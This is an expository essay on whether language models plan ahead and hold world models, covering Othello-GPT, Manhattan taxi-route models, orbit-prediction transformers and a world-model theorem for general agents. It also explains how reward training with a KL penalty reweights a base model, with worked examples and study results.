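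In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that plays chess. According to Nainani and colleagues, Jenner's team detected representations of the best moves up to three ply ahead, where a ply is one player's turn. This shows that a network can learn to look ahead in a game with fixed rules, but three ply can't be converted into a number of tokens for comparison with a language model.

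### Whether models keep alternatives open

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also built path puzzles with two correct routes and one wrong route, none of which shared any nodes. When a model found one correct route, they measured how much information its hidden states contained about the other. On short puzzles, models trained on next-token prediction had 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the wrong one. On long puzzles, the ratio was only 1.45. These models solved 92% of the short puzzles and 60% of the long ones, so they may keep less information about alternatives when a task is harder for them.

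A network that works backwards from the goal would find both correct routes, so finding both doesn't show that it compares them. The base model in the formula exercise gives stronger evidence of competition between alternatives, because suppressing the wrong target let the right one determine the output.

Haiku's switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is less conclusive. Few English words rhyme with "grab it", so a model that had represented only "rabbit" might well have switched to "habit" anyway. Researchers have not shown in any of these cases that a model assigns a value to each option and selects the best, which a definition of planning as search would require.

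### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers call different findings "planning". Information about a rhyme can be present at the line break without affecting the next line, as in Llama 3.1 70B. Someone who accepts a successful probe as evidence of planning will therefore find planning in many more models than someone who requires an intervention to change the text.

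The models also differ on the same prompt. Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the first line of the carrot couplet, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no feature that met their conditions for planning. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, when cues about the sound and about an irresistible urge combined to select the word. This is close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku. The two models' lines are about equally good, so a reader couldn't tell from the text which model had planned.

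Size only partly explains the differences between models. Larger Qwen3 models are better at choosing articles, and larger models generally rhyme better and respond more to steering. Yet steering at the line break works in Gemma 2 9B and fails in Llama 3.1 70B, which has almost eight times as many weights. Ma and Rui do not identify what in the architecture or training of Gemma 3 27B makes the difference. Instruction tuning may also contribute, since Maar and colleagues found that tuned models generally rhymed better and showed stronger signs of planning than their base versions.

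A single model can also plan in one task and improvise in another. Qwen3 14B prepares for "accountant" when it chooses between the articles "a" and "an", but at the start of a line of verse it does little to prepare for the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models acquire such abilities piece by piece, starting with those that reduce the training loss most. Articles occur in nearly every sentence, far more often than couplets. If Hanna and Ameisen are right, these models have no general planning mechanism, and results on rhyming are poor evidence of whether a model plans when it writes code.

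Negative results are harder to interpret than positive ones. A feature clearly had an effect if suppressing it changes a whole line, but if nothing changes, the model may not have planned, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong features, position or strength. Replacing the complete hidden state rules out most of these mistakes at a single position, but a plan spread over several tokens could remain intact.

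All of these models are smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 as its lightweight model, and the largest open model in these experiments has 70 billion weights. The improvement with size makes it plausible that today's leading models plan more often and further ahead, but the results for Llama 3.1 70B are a reason not to assume this from size alone. Testing it requires access to the models' hidden states, which only the developers have for most of the leading models.

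## World models and what they show about planning

*The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, quotes a 2023 interview in which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. If Sutskever is right, a language model that writes well about a city or a board game should contain something like a map or a board. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued the same year that language models lack world models and therefore understand nothing.

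One early experiment supports a modest version of Sutskever's claim. In 2017, Alec Radford of OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found that it had also learned to distinguish angry reviews from happy ones. Angry reviews continue differently from happy ones, so telling them apart improves the network's predictions. Training can reward a network for representing anything that affects the next token.

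Finding a world model in a network doesn't show that the network represents things that rarely affect the next token, or that its representation follows the same rules as the world. It also doesn't show that the network uses this representation to choose between possible futures.

### A definition that a model can fail

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and other systems, and that a world model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. Almost any useful network has a world model under a definition this loose.

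Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a stricter test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. It applies to worlds with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In a board game, the state is the position on the board, each token is a move, and the rules determine which moves are legal and what position each produces. A model recovers such a world if, after any legal sequence of moves, it can produce all the legal continuations and no others.

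This implies two requirements. Histories that lead to the same state must have the same continuations, which Vafa and colleagues call compression. For example, walking a block east and then a block north can lead to the same corner as walking north and then east, and the same streets are open from there. Histories that lead to different states must differ in at least one continuation, which they call distinction. Both tests use only the model's outputs, so they check whether it behaves as if it had a coherent world model.

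Sutskever's claim is correct for a perfect predictor in such a world. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the world if and only if the next tokens it allows are exactly the legal ones in every state. But a model can be almost perfect at this and still contain no information about the state. One example is a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and a thousand rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever has happened so far, suggests a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are seldom full. Two different boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so a test of only the next token can't show whether a model distinguishes them.

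### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence for an internal world model comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Each token represented the square where a player had put a disc. The network received no information about the board, the disc colours or the rules, but on new games its most probable move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

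To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network only on games that start with three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on complete test games was only 0.02%. This is good evidence of extrapolation, in the sense of applying learned rules to unfamiliar sequences, although some of the excluded games reach boards that other openings also reach.

Probes could read the board from the hidden states. The best one misclassified 1.7% of squares, but it was a small two-layer network, and simpler linear probes misclassified more than 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes did worse because the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. A linear probe for these categories classified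 99.6% of squares correctly.

Nanda and colleagues then added vectors to the hidden states to change the colour of a disc in the network's representation. If the network used this representation, its predictions should have matched the legal moves on the altered board. They did, with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the change. Li and colleagues had found that such changes worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

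The board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network also learns simpler methods for positions with few empty squares.

Othello-GPT shows that next-token training can produce a representation of states that the network uses, but it is not evidence of planning. The training games consist of random legal moves, so a network that favoured winning moves would predict those games less well. The correct next-token distribution depends on the current board, and the training objective does not favour any outcome of the game.

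### Beliefs about what the text leaves out

An Othello transcript determines the board, but ordinary text often leaves the situation uncertain. A reader of a detective story may think that the butler is probably guilty, and revise that judgment after each clue. A belief state assigns a probability to each possible situation based on the text so far. It contains everything in that text that helps predict what comes next.

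*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested whether transformers trained on sequences from a process with hidden states represent belief states, which are probabilities over those hidden states. For one of the test processes, the belief states form a fractal when plotted as points with their probabilities as coordinates. The researchers calculated this fractal from the process itself, then found a plane on which the network's projected activations closely matched it.

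Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, used a simpler process. Their data consists of groups of three tokens. A "parent" is plus or minus with equal probability, and each of two "children" matches the parent with a fixed probability, such as 0.8. The tokens come in random order, so a network that reads the children first has to infer the parent from its effects. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the parent is plus is

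- 0.8 after one plus child;
- (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94 after two plus children;
- 0.5 after one plus and one minus.

Mohammadpour and Franke trained networks with only 4,051 weights on three such families of tokens, in which children matched their parents with probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. In one family, they never trained the networks to predict the parent from both children. The networks still predicted it far better than a random baseline, though with about ten times their usual error. Mohammadpour and Franke attribute this to an internal estimate of the parent, which the networks compute in much the same way for every family. When they altered that estimate, the outputs changed as Bayes' rule predicts.

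This is a small but clear example of extrapolation from a learned rule. It also suggests that, in a longer text, a probe could use the network's estimate of a hidden cause to predict a word many tokens away, even if the network hasn't planned that word.

### Taxi routes without a coherent map

Vafa and colleagues applied their stricter tests to directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions through a network of 4,580 intersections. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest under randomly altered street lengths, and one on random walks. They then added detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with a random legal one.

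| | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Intersection decoded by a probe | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression score (perfect is 1) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score (recall; perfect is 1) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
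| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. But it rarely treated two ways of reaching the same place as equivalent, and it almost always failed when the researchers replaced one turn in ten.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's directions. The map from the random-walk model had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors couldn't explain this, because adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

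"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" attributes the failures to incoherent maps, but the model trained on random walks complicates this explanation. It failed the compression test half the time and its map was badly wrong, yet it still coped when detours were forced on half of its turns. Telling different places apart may matter more for handling detours than recognising when two routes lead to the same place. The models trained on shortest routes also had no practice at recovering from a wrong turn, so their failures may reflect unfamiliar situations as well as a bad map. Similarly, an Othello network trained on random games passed both tests and handled forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed.

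A model that has the streets right can still get a route wrong because it can't find a way to the destination. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* therefore repeated the taxi test with destinations that required planning no further ahead than the training routes did. Its networks had 48 layers but only 88 million weights, about the same number as the 12-layer network behind the shortest-route results in the table. The extra depth substantially improved performance, while wider layers made little difference. But depth alone doesn't guarantee a coherent map, since the other two models in the table also had 48 layers.

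Training a model to predict several tokens ahead can make it better at anticipating where a route ends but worsen its record of the legal steps. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states of histories that shared a goal and a next position. On random networks of nodes, the average similarity between these states rose from 0.29 with next-token training to 0.44 when the model learned to predict four tokens. But predicting several tokens also encouraged illegal shortcuts. In a tiny example with two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E, learning to predict two steps ahead strengthened a link from A to D that was not in the data, because C and D both lead to E and the training treated them as partly interchangeable.

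Vafa and colleagues also gave full-sized language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating, but its compression score was only 0.21, meaning that when two sets of clues meant the same thing, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. Current models may be much more consistent.

### Good predictions from the wrong law

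Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns such a law. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

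Their test looks at how the network learns something new. They fine-tuned it on a small number of examples of the force on a planet, then checked how it filled in the rest. A network that already represents masses, distances and velocities should easily pick up Newton's law,

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The network's forces were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for formulas that fitted its predictions in five samples of solar systems, they found five different ones, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that had access to the true states.

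In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of this failure to how the original experiment encoded positions. The experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The network had to learn from scratch which tokens stood for neighbouring positions, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate the distances that Newton's law requires.

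Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the network less sensitive to its own errors. What the network learned depended on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two, probes recovered the forces almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

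The networks that fitted ellipses also made better predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Better prediction therefore went with the less fundamental description, which is strong evidence against reading Sutskever's claim as one about underlying laws. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model, and speculate that only a network with the underlying mechanism could handle situations very unlike its training data.

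Still, the ellipse seems to count as a world model. Because the sun's pull was the same throughout these simulations, the ellipse and the planet's place and direction of travel on it determine the planet's whole future, just as its position and velocity do. Both descriptions could meet the strict requirement about states and transitions. If someone adds a second star, however, the ellipse no longer applies, while Newton's law still does. The choice between the two descriptions therefore matters much more for extrapolation than for predicting ordinary orbits. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, so it remains open whether the network calculates with the forces.

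### What next-token training leaves blurred

A later study by Vafa and colleagues also used Othello. They fine-tuned networks to output the full board. The boards were often wrong, but many of the wrong ones allowed exactly the same next moves as the correct ones. The networks had retained enough information about the board to find the legal moves.

Rofin and colleagues explain this by splitting the training signal, as they did to study pre-caching. Probes were more accurate on squares that affect which moves are legal next than on squares that don't affect them yet, and the gap grew in deeper layers. The signal from the immediate prediction helped the network represent the relevant squares but had no detectable effect on the others. The network learned the others from the loss at later positions and from sharing its weights across positions, which gave it a weaker representation of them.

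A square that doesn't affect which moves are legal now may affect which are legal ten moves later, so a test of only the next move can miss a serious gap in the network's representation of the board. This supports a narrower version of Sutskever's claim, in which training rewards a model for representing the world to the extent that doing so helps with prediction, and most directly when it helps predict the next token.

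Storing the state may even compete with predicting from it, since an ordinary transformer uses the same hidden states for both. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) assigned the two jobs to separate positions. They inserted an extra position after every token to make the prediction, and later positions can read it only for a short time. The original position keeps the information the network needs in the long run.

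This lowered the loss at all five sizes they tested, from 53 million to 1.7 billion weights. The largest model matched an ordinary one trained on 2.6 times as many tokens. A version with the same extra computation but no separation improved less, so the computation can't explain the whole gain. Monea and colleagues didn't test whether the separated states represent the world more accurately. Their result suggests that ordinary models compromise between the two jobs, which may partly explain the blurred boards and maps. It reveals little about planning, because a network may store facts about the past for later use without representing any future word.

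### A map is not a route

A world model represents the current state and what each action would lead to, while a plan is a selection from those actions. A street map shows every route to the station without specifying which to take. Othello-GPT similarly represents the board without favoring any outcome of the game.

A system can also reach a goal without a world model. A commuter who has memorised a list of turns can get to work without knowing how the streets connect, as long as none of the streets on the route is closed. The shortest-route taxi models can't have memorised every route, because they succeeded on new pairs of start and destination. But their success shows that a system can find very good routes with a map that is coherent only along the routes it normally takes.

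The causal definition of planning requires even less of a world model. Claude 3.5 Haiku can prepare a line to end in "rabbit" by representing the word and phrases that lead to it, without simulating a rabbit. Search requires more, because comparing actions by their outcomes requires some way to predict those outcomes.

Finding a world model in a network therefore shows that it has one part of what search requires, but not that it searches. When Nanda and colleagues changed a disc in the network's representation of the current board, the moves it predicted as legal changed too, as they should in any system that tracks the board. To show search, an experiment would need to find that the network represents the positions several different moves would lead to, and that making one of those positions look worse makes the network less likely to choose the move that leads to it.

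### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned the rules of its environment. They also show that an observer can recover those rules from the agent's choices alone.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can see the current state.
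- The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and doesn't change over time.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- For every goal of up to n steps in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

The proof relies on goals that include alternatives, such as "fix the machine or find an engineer". Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. An observer offers the agent a choice between two goals: get at most 30 openings from 100 pulls, or get more than 30. A competent agent commits to whichever is more likely. The observer can estimate how often the lever works by changing the number 30 and noting where the agent's choice switches.

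If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose an agent is at least half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5) on goals of up to 101 steps. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.5, the estimate of that probability is off by at most 0.1. With goals of up to 10,001 steps, the error limit falls to 0.01. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. At 101 steps, the error limit for an outcome with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.006, six times the probability, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about that outcome.

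The theorem gives no useful guarantee for agents with one-step goals, which concern only the immediate result of an action. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at these goals without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Next-token predictors may still need a world model, because "one step" here describes the agent's goals, and a next-token distribution can depend on everything that might follow.

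Real agents may do very well at some goals and fail at others, which violates the theorem's assumption about success. Richens and colleagues tested this case by training agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover the environment's rules from them with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state or that choose at random, and shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough.

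The converse of the theorem is false, since an agent can have an accurate world model and still fail at its goals. Richens and colleagues mention errors in planning as one possible reason. A system could also have an accurate world model without pursuing any goal.

The theorem also doesn't show that a capable agent plans. As Richens and colleagues point out, it proves that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses one. An agent could look up each action in an enormous table that lists the best action for every history and goal. An observer could recover the rules of the environment from the table by the same method. Whoever made the table would have needed that information, but the agent could use the table without predicting or comparing outcomes.

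The theorem requires success across many different goals, so the taxi models, which found nearly perfect routes despite having incoherent maps, are not counterexamples. They were good at only one kind of goal, and the shortest-route models did badly once a detour took them somewhere unexpected. The theorem would apply more naturally to a language model that could carry out almost any long task described in a prompt, although it assumes a finite world with fixed rules, and a conversation or an open-ended software project is far from that. For such a model, the theorem gives a reason to expect a representation of how the task works, but it doesn't establish whether the model uses that representation to compare possible actions.

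## What changes after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives the best reason to stop calling a language model a predictor, because it trains the model without a true next token to predict. In pretraining, a document supplies that token at every position. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, a program or a person scores the complete answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This change in the training objective doesn't by itself show what happens to the model's output, to the computation inside a forward pass or to the behaviour over a whole text.

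### Scoring a whole answer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second network to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, and use its scores as rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running tests on code. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the people who named this method first meant to call it reinforcement learning with "ground truth" rewards.

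Suppose a model makes eight attempts at 17 × 24, and two of them end in 408. In a simplified version of a common method, the weight of each attempt is its reward minus the average reward of the group. The correct attempts get 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the others get 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training then adjusts the network to raise the total, over all eight attempts, of

weight × [log π(y₁ | prompt) + log π(y₂ | prompt, y₁) + …]

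where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens the model wrote and π is the probability it gives them. Pretraining raises the same kind of sum, but with a weight of 1 and with tokens from a document. The arithmetic is nearly identical, and the difference lies in where the tokens come from and why they become more likely. A pointless detour in a correct attempt gets the same push as the step that solved the problem, because the only score is for the whole.

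The model can still be wrong in the everyday sense, because 408 is a reference answer. But only the final number has a reference. Two correct attempts may share hardly a sentence and still receive the same reward. When a program is graded by running tests, even the finished text has no single correct version.

Researchers therefore call the network a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. A policy also learns from the results of its own actions. In the puzzle of the two boxes, a model trained only on an expert's records treated its own coin toss as evidence about the prize. A policy that opens the boxes itself finds the prize half the time, which is the information missing from the expert's records.

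### Guessing a move and choosing one

McGoldrick (2026) made this argument in a short blog post, *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, and programmers debated it at length online in September 2026. McGoldrick accepts the word "prediction" for pretraining and thinks that a base model probably behaves as a next-token predictor too. But when a model is trained with verifiable rewards, a token becomes more likely because the answer that contained it scored well, whether or not anyone has written that answer before.

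The post compares two chess systems. One is trained on a large database of grandmaster games and outputs the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other is an idealised engine that has explored every possible game and plays the move with the best chance of winning. McGoldrick is happy to call the first a next-move predictor, but finds the name strange for the engine, which doesn't choose its moves to match a dataset. Downes (2026), in a brief commentary, found this convincing. Another blog post, *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, makes the same distinction.

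No language model has explored every possible text, and one objection in the debate was that this makes the idealised engine a poor comparison. The difference doesn't matter much, because an ordinary chess program that has learned from a limited number of its own games isn't guessing what a grandmaster played either.

Other participants replied that choosing a token because it will probably lead to a reward is still predicting. Someone answered that a football coach has to predict how various plays would turn out before choosing one, yet nobody calls the choice a prediction. This seems right. A coach who calls a bad play has made a bad decision, but hasn't predicted the next play incorrectly, because there was no true next play to predict.

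A reader of *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* defended the term differently. The reader wrote that people who use it often know about reinforcement learning, and mean that many of the models' weaknesses still arise because so much of their development is next-token prediction. Whether they are right depends on how far reward training moves a model away from its base model.

### The objective and its optimum

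If developers trained a model only to maximise reward, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a well-chosen reward, and nobody would want a model that could write only one sentence, even if that sentence were the best possible reply. In practice, a milder form of collapse makes text repetitive and less fluent, and Korbak and colleagues list examples from translation, summarisation, story generation and code.

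The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. If p is the base model's distribution over complete answers and π is the trained model's, training tries to maximise

J(π) = average reward under π − β × KL(π, p)

The KL divergence measures how far π has moved:

KL(π, p) = Σ π(y) × log [π(y) / p(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every answer, and it grows as the trained model assigns more probability to answers that were unlikely under the base model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for differing from the base model.

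This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the answer's reward. Suppose that a base model, asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Sydney" with probability 0.7 and "Canberra" with probability 0.3. "Sydney" earns a reward of 0, "Canberra" earns 1, and β is 0.5. The weights are then

- Sydney: 0.7 × exp(0) = 0.70
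- Canberra: 0.3 × exp(2) = 2.22

Dividing each by their total of 2.92 gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.24 and "Canberra" 0.76.

The best policy still gives the wrong answer about a quarter of the time because answering "Canberra" more often would increase the KL penalty by more than the reward. A policy that always answered "Canberra" would earn a reward of 1, but its KL divergence from the base model would be log(1/0.3), or 1.20. The penalty is half of that, 0.60, which leaves a score of 0.40. The base model has no penalty and scores 0.30. A policy that answers "Canberra" 76% of the time earns an average reward of 0.76 with a penalty of 0.22, so it scores 0.54. A smaller β reduces the penalty for moving away from the base model. With β at 0.1, the best policy answers "Canberra" 99.99% of the time, and with β at 5 it does so only 34% of the time.

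The proof is short. Call the best policy π* and the total weight Z, so that π*(y) = p(y)exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Solving this for r(y) and putting the result into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

β log Z does not depend on the policy, and the remaining KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. In the example, β log Z is 0.5 × log 2.92 ≈ 0.54, the value found above. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same result for an agent's complete sequence of steps.

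### A prediction reweighted by reward

Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, because it treats the model as a way to find the best action, while developers want to keep a varied distribution. They also cite a method that minimises a different divergence and gets about as close to the desired behaviour, though it isn't equivalent to maximising any reward. Since minimising a divergence works even without a reward, while maximising reward without the penalty leads to collapse, the good results seem to come from the divergence.

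This gives defenders of "prediction" a good reply to McGoldrick. If the trained model approximates the base model's distribution, reweighted by reward, then it still estimates how text continues, with an extra condition.

The argument that a model still predicts after reinforcement learning is most persuasive when the reward is all or nothing. Suppose developers want a chatbot that never swears. They could sample from the unchanged base model, discard any reply that contains a swear word and draw again. The remaining replies follow the base model's distribution, conditional on containing no swear words. A network trained to produce that distribution directly is estimating a conditional probability, which is what statisticians mean by "prediction". Training with rewards of 0 and 1 leads to nearly the same distribution when β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the base model, is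 small. Wrong answers almost vanish, and correct ones keep their relative frequencies. If the base model wrote one correct proof twice as often as another, the trained model should too. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective preserves that ratio.

The formula also applies to single tokens. At each step, the best policy multiplies the base model's probability for a token by the average of exp(r/β) over everything the base model might write after it. Suppose a base model starts half of its solutions with "Let" and half with "Clearly". Of those that start with "Let", half turn out to be correct, against one in ten of those that start with "Clearly". With β at 0.5, the averages are

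- Let: 0.5 × 7.39 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.19
- Clearly: 0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.64

The best policy therefore starts with "Let" 72% of the time. The logarithm of each average corresponds to the soft value in Blondel and colleagues' equation, so the probability of the opening word now depends on the outcomes of whole solutions. As with "a" and "an", the network may have learned only that "Let" is a good opening.

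The reply has limits, some of which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. The formula describes the best possible policy, which a real network may be unable to represent or may stop training long before reaching. They also note that their account doesn't yet explain why average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as other researchers had measured. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that, in practice, explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. Some newer training methods leave the penalty out, so the objective no longer refers to the base model, which matters only as a starting point.

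For any distribution q that gives no probability to answers the base model rules out, a reward of β log(q(y)/p(y)) makes the formula give exactly q. Every trained model is therefore a reweighted version of its base model under some reward, just as every distribution over texts obeys the chain rule. The description is informative only if the reward is simple and the reweighting moderate. If an answer has a base probability of one in a million and β is 0.05, a reward of 1 is enough to make it almost certain. Someone could still call the result a prediction "given that the answer is good", but nearly all the information about what to write would come from the reward.

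It is also hard to say what the 0.76 for "Canberra" predicts. It is a compromise between 0.3, the base model's estimate of the share of existing texts that say "Canberra", and 1, the probability both that Canberra is the capital and that the answer will earn the reward. A different β would have given a different number. The 0.76 describes what the policy does. To call it a prediction, we would need a population of texts for it to describe, and for intermediate values of β no one has a use for such a population except to define the policy.

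### Worse at predicting other people's text

If reward training changes the probabilities, the trained model should become worse at predicting ordinary text. Suppose that documents really do say "Sydney" 70% of the time. The base model's average penalty under the pretraining loss is then 0.61, and the reweighted model's is

0.7 × (−log 0.24) + 0.3 × (−log 0.76) = 1.08

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by comparing base models from two families, Llama 2 and OLMo, with chat versions trained on human preferences. They used nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers, news and conversations with chatbots. The chat versions always had higher perplexity than the base models they came from, even on conversations with chatbots, the kind of text that chat training is supposed to teach.

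Li and colleagues then trained every model further on each collection, to see whether the chat versions still had the ability but had stopped using it. The gap remained after this training. The formula doesn't imply this result, since a moderate reweighting should be fairly easy to undo. They say only that the old ability isn't trivial to recover. The chat versions had also learned from example conversations before any reward training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewards.

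The chat models were much better than the base models at predicting their own text. When they continued it, their top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On human-written text, the chat models were slightly less certain than the base models. Linear probes also predicted a model's own tokens, up to three positions ahead, more accurately for the chat version of Llama 2 7B than for the base version.

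To find out what made the text so predictable, Li and colleagues drew 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and aligned them with a method biologists use to compare genetic sequences. Answers from the chat models shared passages word for word and in the same order, with varied text in between. On average, a quarter of the answers to a prompt shared a passage about a sentence long. The base model's answers to the same prompts did not show this pattern, even after the researchers adjusted the sampling so that both models used equally varied wording.

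Li and colleagues call these shared passages "implicit blueprints" and suggest that a trade-off between acting and predicting may be fundamental. A predictor has to preserve the real uncertainty about what people will write, while an agent working towards a distant goal benefits from being able to count on its own later actions, much as Bratman's planners do. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for planning is weak by the causal definition because the researchers made no interventions. The shared passages could arise because each one makes the next likely, without any hidden state representing the last passage when the first one begins. The researchers also point out that more predictable text is easier for a probe to predict. Their measurements describe models from 2023 and 2024, but the reasoning about uncertainty doesn't depend on a particular model.

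### Few tokens, large effects

A more recent study, *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026), supports the view that reward training leaves most of the predictor intact. It compared Qwen2.5 32B with two versions of it trained on verifiable rewards. The trained versions solved problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. At every position in these solutions, the study ran the base model and the trained one on the same preceding text and measured how much their next-token distributions differed.

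The version trained with SimpleRL, a cautious recipe, showed almost no difference from the base model at more than 98% of positions. For the version trained with DAPO, which uses no KL penalty, the figure was more than 83%. The differences were larger near the beginning of a solution, where the model chooses an approach, and rose a little again near the end. Fine-tuning the same base model on example solutions altered many more positions, so further training doesn't always change so few.

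Even where the distributions differed, the trained model's most likely token was usually already likely under the base model. It was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. One would expect this from a moderate reweighting, and it happened with DAPO even though nothing in that objective kept the model close to its base.

The team then tested whether these few positions mattered. One model wrote the solution, and wherever the two distributions differed by more than a set amount, the program drew the token from the other model instead. The percentages count only swaps that actually changed the token:

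| Model writing the solution | Source of the swapped tokens | Tokens changed | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | SimpleRL | 3.9% | 8% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | base | 5.0% | 26% | about 8% |
| base | DAPO | 7.8% | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO | base | 10.1% | 45% | about 8% |

Replacing about 38 of the base model's tokens per solution with SimpleRL's choices was enough to give it all of SimpleRL's improvement, and replacing about 29 of SimpleRL's tokens with the base model's choices was enough to remove that improvement. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so no single token determined the result. Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable to a human reader, but they made the solution go wrong.

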